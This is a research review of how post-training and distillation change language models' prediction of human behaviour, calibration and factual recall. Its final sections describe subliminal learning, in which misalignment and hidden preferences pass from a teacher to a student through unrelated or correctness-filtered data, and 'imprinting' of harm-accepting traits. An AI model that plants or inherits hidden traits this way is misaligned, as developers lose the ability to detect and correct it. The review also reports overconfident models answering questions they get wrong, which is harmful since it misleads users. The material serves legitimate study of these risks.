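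Persona induction, which means telling a model who the participant is, had a negligible effect on prediction in tests by Binz and colleagues, although it should help a model that can simulate many people. They put a short interview before each transcript, with questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses or questionnaire scores. The effect size d ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. The effect was still negligible in experiments on child development, where age does affect behaviour.

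This is weaker evidence against the simulator view than it looks, because the transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses. Fifty of someone's choices in a gambling task probably predict the next one better than their nationality does. Earlier studies found that descriptions can help a model match the spread of answers across a population, but that is a different task. The descriptions helped base models no more than instruction-tuned ones, so post-training can't explain the null result.

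### Games where post-training hurts and where it helps

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. Most of its tests use multi-round games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with delay. In persuasion, a seller who may be lying recommends products to a buyer over 20 rounds. In negotiation, a buyer and seller haggle over a price. The matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, are each played ten times. The data contain 10,050 human decisions.

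Shapira and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to an option such as "accept" at each decision, then correlated these probabilities with what people did. They excluded pairs of models if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available options, or if both correlations were below 0.3. They then counted how often each kind of model had the higher correlation. They ran the same comparison on matrix games played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

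| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models led 213 to 22 overall in the multi-round games, and their lead persisted under several controls. They still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or both received the chat template. Asking the models to predict as an expert, a selfish player or an outside observer made little difference.

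In bargaining, the post-trained models led by 61 to 32 in the first round, but the base models led by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the difference between normative and descriptive models of behaviour. Post-training teaches a model what people approve of or what a textbook recommends, which helps when people behave that way, as they often do in a simple game with no history. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the base model was trained on a great deal of text about people doing so.

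To test this, they calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

The one-shot result needs some caution. In the paper's results for individual pairs, nearly every model's correlation with human choices in these games is close to zero, and none is above 0.16. The paper's 0.3 rule should have excluded all of these pairs. The count of 57 to 14 may come from a differently processed version of the data or partly reflect noise. The lottery result is more reliable because many models reached correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. However, the distilled Qwen3 models go against the trend. Four of the five original releases (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) predicted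 lottery choices slightly worse than their base models.

The change after round one could also occur because post-trained models are worse at learning from the record of earlier rounds, whatever the people in it did. That would be a loss of in-context steerability, and distinguishing it from a normative bias would require games in which people's later moves match textbook predictions. Either way, the post-trained models can't simply have lost their knowledge of how people behave, because they would then do worse on the lotteries too.

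### Training that improves prediction

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which contains over 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had not trained on. The estimate is imprecise, but the gain is at least as large as the typical loss from turning a base model into an assistant.

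Centaur learned by supervised fine-tuning, the method also used in trace distillation. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to predict people's choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) had a model write out its reasoning before predicting people's choices between risky options, and rewarded it for matching how often people chose each option. The model predicted about as accurately as models trained by supervised fine-tuning, including one trained in Centaur's style. So both methods can preserve or improve predictions of people when human behaviour is the target. The effect of heavy distillation on those predictions should depend mainly on how far the teacher's text departs from what people write.

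### A loss with no teacher

All the comparisons of released models change both the training text and the training objective. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, separated the two by training only on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, along with other users' votes on them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several human answers to each question. They weighted every answer equally in the control condition and gave more weight to either popular or unpopular answers in the others. They then measured the penalty on human answers to new questions.

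Suppose 60% of people answer a question briefly and 40% thoroughly. If thorough answers count double, the training target becomes 43% brief and 57% thorough, and a model that learns it perfectly has an extra loss of 0.06 nats per answer when predicting real people. If brief answers count double instead, the target becomes 75% brief and 25% thorough, and the extra loss is 0.05 nats. Any unequal weighting moves the target away from what people do. Yuan and colleagues call the distance between the answers people give and the answers they prefer the Turing-test gap.

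The training results matched the arithmetic. Strong weighting in either direction raised the penalty on new human answers above the control's for both models and both websites. In 40 further runs, Yuan and colleagues shuffled the weights at random among the answers to each question. The penalty rose every time, by at least as much as when the weights followed the votes. Running DPO on pairs of human answers, starting from models already fitted to human answers, also raised the penalty in all four settings.

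This bears on distillation because a correctness filter is an extreme form of weighting that gives wrong answers zero weight. A model trained on human-written solutions filtered for correctness would underestimate how often people get things wrong. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Some of the loss on Psych-201 would therefore have occurred even if people had written all the post-training data.

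They also tested ways to make the models' answers more like people's. A classifier could tell the original assistants' answers from human ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on human answers made the two much harder to tell apart, and it brought the length and variety of the models' answers closer to people's, even on the website not used in training. A prompt describing an ordinary forum user shortened the answers but recovered less of the variety between people. The improvement on the second website favours the view that post-training suppresses some knowledge of how people write, but the fine-tuning could also have newly taught the models general habits of forum writing.

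### Human processing times

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing trace distillation on its own. They compared the lengths of models' reasoning with human response times, and DeepSeek's six student models matched people less well than the six instruction-tuned models did (p = 0.011).

In a second analysis, Hu and colleagues standardised the lengths within each task, so that only differences between problems in the same task counted, and then combined the tasks. By this measure, every student matched people less well than the instruction-tuned model of the same size. The correlations averaged 0.21 for the students and 0.38 for the instruction-tuned models.

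Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from the instruction-tuned model it is paired with, so only this pair gives a direct before-and-after comparison. This pair also shows the largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.06. The model's similarity to R1 fell too, from 0.42 to 0.18. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on this student, so fine-tuning on the teacher's data is by far the most likely cause.

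However, this test measures how the models allocate effort when they solve problems themselves, not how well they predict people. A student model that writes a long trace for 42 − 86 might still correctly predict that people find the sum easy. The result shows that trace distillation can remove a human-like pattern from a model's behaviour, but that behaviour is only related to predictive knowledge and isn't a measure of it.

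### How much of the loss belongs to distillation

These studies show that post-training usually makes models worse at predicting people, but not how much of the loss comes from distillation. Yuan and colleagues show that some loss occurs without a teacher. Shapira and colleagues' results for individual pairs also suggest that a very large loss can occur without heavy distillation. Here are the average correlations with people's decisions in bargaining for two model families.

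| | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | −0.29 |

The Qwen3 models are heavily distilled, while Meta relied much more on human-annotated data and preference training for the original Llama 3 assistants. The Llama assistants lost about twice as much predictive ability as the Qwen3 models, and tended to predict that people would accept offers that those people actually rejected. This makes it hard to argue that distillation is the main reason assistants predict people badly. But the families differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation harms prediction less than preference training does.

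A much cleaner test would take little compute. Three of DeepSeek's student models started from general-purpose base models, their only post-training was fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, and the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models are public. Scoring all six models on Psych-201 would show how that dataset changed their predictions of people. Fine-tuning the same base models on a similar number of human-written solutions, filtered in the same way, would then show how much of the change came from training on a teacher model's outputs.

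## Calibration and factual knowledge after distillation

The psychology experiments scored the probabilities a model gave to other people's answers. Calibration is a similar check on the model's own answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Pretraining directly rewards accurate probabilities, so poor calibration after distillation would be a further sign that the later training had damaged the base model's predictions.

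### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and three are right. It gives the other five with 50% confidence, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.10. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

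A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a second model that assigned 50% confidence to all ten answers and got five right would have an ECE of 0. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.60 for the first model and 0.50 for the second, which is no better than chance.

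ECE also depends on how hard the test is. A model whose confidence is always 90% has an ECE of 0.20 on a test where it scores 70%, and 0.83 on one where it scores 7%.

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer, the confidence it states when asked, or how often it repeats an answer when sampled many times. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

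### Where post-training loses calibration

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report made the problem widely known by showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that RLHF damaged its calibration. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent releases, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results.

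Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They took six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and measured the token probabilities for the four options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the instruction-tuned models on plain text, and 0.220 for the instruction-tuned models with the chat template. Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from changes to the weights during post-training.

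The heavily distilled Qwen3 assistants lost about twice as much as the Llama 3.1 ones (0.20 and 0.10, compared with 0.10 and 0.05). But the Qwen3 models are also about half the size, and the smaller model lost more in every family.

The same study showed each model a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Models gave identical answers more confidence when the text presented them as the assistant's rather than the user's. Confidence was 16 percentage points higher when measured by token probabilities and 27 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence. The measured benefit may be overstated, because the test covered all four options for each question. Three of the four are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option improves the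 score.

Base models are also well calibrated only in the probabilities they assign. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the six base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the assistants.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 through post-training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer choices. The table gives the ECE after each stage.

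| Source of confidence | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

After fine-tuning, token probabilities were less well calibrated than the base model's, and they kept getting worse. The calibration of stated confidence and agreement improved over the same stages, until all three were about equally poorly calibrated. Preference training and reinforcement learning would therefore appear to harm calibration in a study that used only token probabilities, but to improve it in one that used only stated confidence.

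Part of the explanation may be preference collapse, a term Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) use in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference training tends to make the model favour that answer well over 70% of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing, because a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer and an admission of ignorance receives none.

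Distillation can itself make a model overconfident. Even if a student copies its teacher's answer frequencies perfectly, its probabilities reflect how often the teacher gives each answer rather than how likely that answer is to be correct. If the teacher states obscure facts without hedging because it usually has them right, the student learns to do the same, even for facts it has wrong. Filtering the teacher's answers for correctness makes this worse because it removes every example where the teacher was confident and wrong.

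### Repairs that use the base model

If the base model is still well calibrated, it can provide confidence scores for the assistant's answers. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the base model is given the question and the assistant's answer, and the confidence score is the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, this cut ECE from 0.212 to 0.027 for the finished Olmo 2 and from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without any labelled answers. It worked less well on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where the ECE for the three models tested stayed between 0.23 and 0.32.

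A second version avoids running the whole base model. Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map from the assistant's final internal state to the base model's, then applied the base model's output layer. This version's average ECE across all tests was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the full method. A linear map can't recover information missing from its input, so the assistant's internal states must still contain much of what the base model uses to evaluate an answer. This is good evidence that ordinary post-training hides calibration more than it destroys it, though Tan and colleagues did not test long reasoning.

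Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning requires only the finished assistant. They train it further on questions and answers from a particular subject and, where necessary, add a penalty for the gap between confidence and accuracy. This reduced the ECE of several preference-trained models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. They also argue that a model can't remain perfectly calibrated beyond some level of accuracy, so further fine-tuning for accuracy eventually worsens calibration.

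### Distilled reasoning models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compares one of DeepSeek's students directly with its base model. The researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table shows the ECE for this student and three other reasoning models.

| | Before | After |
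|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 14B (traces only) | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B (distilled) | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| DeepMath-Zero, 7B (reinforcement learning, no teacher) | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning) | 0.146 | 0.120 |

DeepSeek's student is the clearest case of heavy distillation on traces, and its calibration hardly changed. Qwen3-14B lost about five times as much calibration. Its training included on-policy distillation, which should make samples agree more often whether or not they are right, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that stage. DeepMath-Zero, which had no teacher, also lost more than DeepSeek's student. These results come from one benchmark and one measure of confidence, so they aren't conclusive, but they give little support to the idea that training on traces ruins calibration.

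Results for stated confidence seem to conflict at first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two were about equally accurate on TriviaQA, but the student's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042 and the instruction-tuned model's was 0.129. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the student's long reasoning. In their tests, calibration improved as a trace went on and got worse when they removed steps such as trying an alternative answer. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

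Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested the same pair on harder material.

| | Instruction-tuned: accuracy | Instruction-tuned: ECE | Student: accuracy | Student: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7% | 0.752 | 65.7% | 0.240 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4% | 0.411 | 62.6% | 0.217 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3% | 0.623 | 7.3% | 0.702 |

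The student's ECE on AIME fell because it solved far more problems, not because it became less confident. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% for the student. The student's confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.81.

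The same calculation puts the student's average confidence on SimpleQA at about 78%, though it answers only 7% of the questions correctly. Yoon and colleagues noticed that this student rarely states a confidence below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but guarantees a large calibration error on SimpleQA. Long reasoning seems to help a student rank its answers and adjust its confidence within its usual range, but not to teach it to report that it is probably wrong.

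Reinforcement learning after distillation has had mixed effects on calibration. Zeng and colleagues found better calibration on most tests in two models that other developers had made by training DeepSeek's students further. But *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding the model only for correct answers raised the ECE of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GPQA-Diamond from 0.218 to 0.272, with the same pattern in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Adding a reward for the gap in confidence between right and wrong reasoning prevented the rise.

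In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better signal of correctness inside Qwen3-14B. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on TriviaQA questions alone. The probe uses the model's internal state just before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right.

| | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
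| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The model's internal state therefore differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, but its stated confidence mostly doesn't reflect this difference. The probe is much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65.

Xi and colleagues then used distillation to fix the model's calibration. They sampled reasoning traces from the finished model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, discarded traces whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and fine-tuned the base model on the rest. The student's ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.113 on the other three sets, compared with 0.542 for the original model. A student trained without the new numbers was nearly as badly calibrated as the original.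 Since the main difference between the two students was the confidence written in their training data, this is strong evidence that a student copies its teacher's overconfidence from the text, and that distillation can transfer good calibration just as well.

Yao and colleagues claimed that distilled models lose this information from their internal states. Their evidence is weak, because nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. The match could be a mistake in the table or a sign that the probe learned nothing.

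### Self-distillation and expressions of doubt

In self-distillation, the teacher's prompt includes a solution, so its responses express little doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student used them about 183 times per response on hard mathematics problems, and about 9 times when the prompt contained a full solution. Responses were also much shorter with the solution, but the rate per thousand tokens still fell from 14 to 5.

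Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned this student on 800 of its own correct responses, written either with or without the solution in view.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| After 800 unaided responses | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| After 800 responses with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Both training sets contained only correct answers, so the damage came from how the model had written them. Responses written while the model could see a solution skip the search it needs when it has none. On-policy self-distillation caused a similar loss, reducing the AIME 2024 score by about 40%. The loss was larger when the teacher was updated along with the student, because the teacher then took on the student's increased confidence.

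An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), told models to leave out expressions of doubt and fine-tuned them on 800 of the resulting correct traces. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. All four scores are multiples of 1/30, so the test may have had only 30 problems, in which case the drops are two and four problems.

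Kim and colleagues tested whether the words themselves matter by penalising them during ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance fell, but less than under self-distillation. Responses also became shorter, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of losing the checking that usually follows them.

Self-distillation doesn't always do this harm. On chemistry questions, it removed the same words but raised scores faster than reinforcement learning did. That dataset has 2,400 questions but only six types, and the test questions come from the same types. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B also learned quickly by self-distillation from up to 128 problems. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning, and it did worse on problems from other tests. Expressing doubt seems to help mainly on unfamiliar problems. Kim and colleagues counted words and did not measure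 calibration, but Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that cutting exploratory steps would harm calibration too.

### Factual recall

A well-calibrated model may still recall few facts, so factual recall needs a separate test. Yao and colleagues compared four of DeepSeek's distilled models with their starting models, which keeps size constant. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

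| | SimpleQA: before | SimpleQA: after | TriviaQA: before | TriviaQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen, 32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama, 8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama, 70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Most scores fell, and the smaller Llama model lost the most on TriviaQA. R1 itself scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, so its students did not acquire its factual knowledge. Training data that is mostly mathematics and code gives a student little chance to learn facts.

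The students did pick up R1's readiness to answer. Zeng and colleagues counted how often models declined to answer questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, which covers current facts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 times, DeepSeek's 32B student 76 times, and R1 81 times. The student was only slightly more accurate than the instruction-tuned model, so most of its extra answers were wrong. This is the clearest way distillation increases hallucination. The student answers about as readily as R1 but is right about a quarter as often on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA calibration scores are also not quite comparable, because they cover only attempted questions and the instruction-tuned model declined many.

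Some of the lost accuracy comes from repetitive reasoning rather than lost knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that 18% of the wrong answers one of DeepSeek's Qwen students gave on TriviaQA involved flaw repetition, where the model keeps repeating the same faulty idea, often until it reaches its length limit. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama student failed this way equally often, repetition could account for up to 9 of the 16 points it lost. The size of the weight change doesn't explain the losses either. GLM-4-Z1-32B moved more than three times as far from its base model as DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student did, yet GLM's factual accuracy rose.

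Average scores can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore tracked individual questions across nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sets of questions. They counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

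forgetting by chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 5.3 points of the right-to-wrong changes, so the model forgot the answers to 6.7% of the questions even though its average score didn't change.

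For reasoning models trained from a base model, including several of DeepSeek's students, forgetting was generally below 10%, but it was between 10% and 20% for general knowledge and above 20% for questions about culture. Gains in mathematics and logic were large. Ordinary instruction tuning caused about as much forgetting, which suggests that training on long reasoning traces isn't unusually harmful. The content of the data may matter more. Models fine-tuned on large sets of reasoning about code forgot a lot, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, forgot much less. Averaging a trained model's weights with those of its base did not reliably reduce forgetting.

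Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer after training may mean only that the model no longer produces the fact when asked in that way. Some of the code models answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. DeepSeek's students never learned many of R1's facts, and loops and formatting have made some of the base model's facts harder to elicit. Some of the base model's facts may also be gone. Nobody has yet shown how many by trying to recover them, for example with different prompts or a little unrelated training.

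In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a way to repair a student after distillation when its original training data is unavailable. They train the student on a small set of answer pairs to prefer true or ethical answers over bad ones, and use a substitute dataset to limit changes to its other predictions. In students from the GPT-2 family, their log-odds measure improved by 1.6% to 4.8% for truthfulness and 5.3% to 8.6% for ethics, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. These gains are modest, and the largest student they tested has 1.2 billion parameters and does no long reasoning. The method may also do little for a student that answers questions it should decline, because it changes only which of two answers the student prefers.

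## Swapping teachers to see which traits a student inherits

R1's students picked up its readiness to answer obscure questions but not the knowledge needed to answer them. Comparisons of finished models can't show what else a student inherits from its teacher, because the models differ in too many other ways. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers train copies of one student on the same prompts with the same settings and change only the model that writes the answers. They then measure a behaviour that the training prompts don't call for, such as which animal the student names as its favourite. If one teacher's students consistently differ from another's, the difference must come from the teachers' answers.

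The design needs a control teacher without the trait, because fine-tuning on almost any text shifts a model's behaviour somewhat. If a teacher prefers owls and its student names the owl 20% of the time, that is evidence of inheritance only when students of an ordinary teacher name it less often.

Students inherit their teacher's style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their own teacher's characteristic sequences of parts of speech more than other teachers'. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on identical prompts reasoned for about as long as their respective teachers. They inherited ability less reliably. In the same study, Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, with 27.0 on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt, but its student scored the lowest of all the students,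 at 19.7.

### Owls in number sequences

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can pass through text that has no visible connection to it. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict numbers-only format and fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they call subliminal learning.

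*Nature* published the study in 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way, including through reasoning traces. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning became misaligned, even though Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that reached the right answer and looked aligned. The correctness filter used in trace distillation would not have prevented the transfer.

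The paper also proves a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their topic, moves the student towards the teacher.

A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's answer to a number prompt is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Making the teacher like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number answer to 0.1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to answer 0.1. Since a and b affect the answer equally, training raises both equally and stops when each is 0.05. The student then has half its teacher's liking for owls, though it was trained only on numbers. In a model with a different starting point, the number answer might depend on b and a third weight, and the same training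 would leave its liking for owls at 0.

In the experiments, too, the effect mostly disappeared when the base models differed. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. The owl result therefore implies less about heavy distillation, since most reasoning students, including DeepSeek's six, have a different base model from their teacher. The result applies most directly to self-distillation.

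### How dependable the effect is

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and found a clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. The effect also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But it named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The training also reduced the share of Qwen's answers about animals that were valid one-word answers, from 99% to about half.

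Most experiments with open models train a low-rank adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that this restriction strengthens the effect. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. They report each setting at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

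Large-scale distillation normally changes all the weights, which should weaken the effect, but it also uses much more data. Feng and colleagues found that increasing the number of distinct examples strengthens transfer, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than a rank-2 adapter did.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that more data makes the inherited trait more specific as well as stronger. With 1,000 examples, a student of a tiger-loving teacher might come to favour lions. The teacher's own animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 of 16 with 40,000. They also gave a teacher a system prompt that made it malicious. Students trained on its numbers gave unsafe answers 11% of the time with 10,000 examples and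 34% with 40,000, compared with 2% for the control student. A developer who checks for inherited traits on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss one that appears at full scale.

### Opposed teachers, correct answers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used ordinary questions instead of number sequences, which teach nothing useful and so are a poor model of real distillation. Tang and Yen trained copies of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices in short scenarios about safety and operational goals, producing a harm-accepting teacher and a harm-avoiding one. Both teachers and an unaltered copy then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three versions could answer correctly, with one correct answer per question from each version. They fine-tuned three students on these answers, then repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

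The students took ManagerBench, where a model running some operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a new routing system would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table gives harm avoidance, the percentage of such scenarios in which the student chose the safe option. The last column gives the imprinting gap, the percentage-point difference in harm avoidance between the students of the two opposed teachers, calculated before rounding.

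| Teachers and student | Before | Harm-accepting | Unaltered | Harm-avoiding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 to Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral to Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
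| Mistral to Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The gap of 27.7 points is probably a little high. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2, so the average over all three runs is 23.2. Qwen2.5-7B also comes from the same company as its teacher, so IBM's Granite is better evidence that a trait can cross between model families. Granite's gap averaged 19.6 points over three runs.

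Training with the unaltered Qwen3 teacher is closest to ordinary distillation, because nobody planted a trait in it. This teacher chose the safe option 51% of the time, and all three of its students moved towards that figure, by 10 to 21 points. Some of this shift could come from training on careful step-by-step answers, whoever wrote them, but the experiment doesn't test that possibility. The unaltered Mistral teacher produced no such pattern.

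Why the Mistral teachers had less influence is unclear. Their harm avoidance differed by 27 points, nearly as much as the 31 points between the Qwen3 teachers, so the size of the gap doesn't explain it. Even Ministral-8B, which shares a developer with the Mistral teachers, inherited less from them than from the Qwen3 teachers.

The safer students also became more cautious when only property was at risk. The harm-avoiding teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student took the practical option in 85% of those scenarios, down from 94% before distillation. It had learned to weigh goals against losses differently, and extra concern for people was only part of that change.

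### A small share of the tokens

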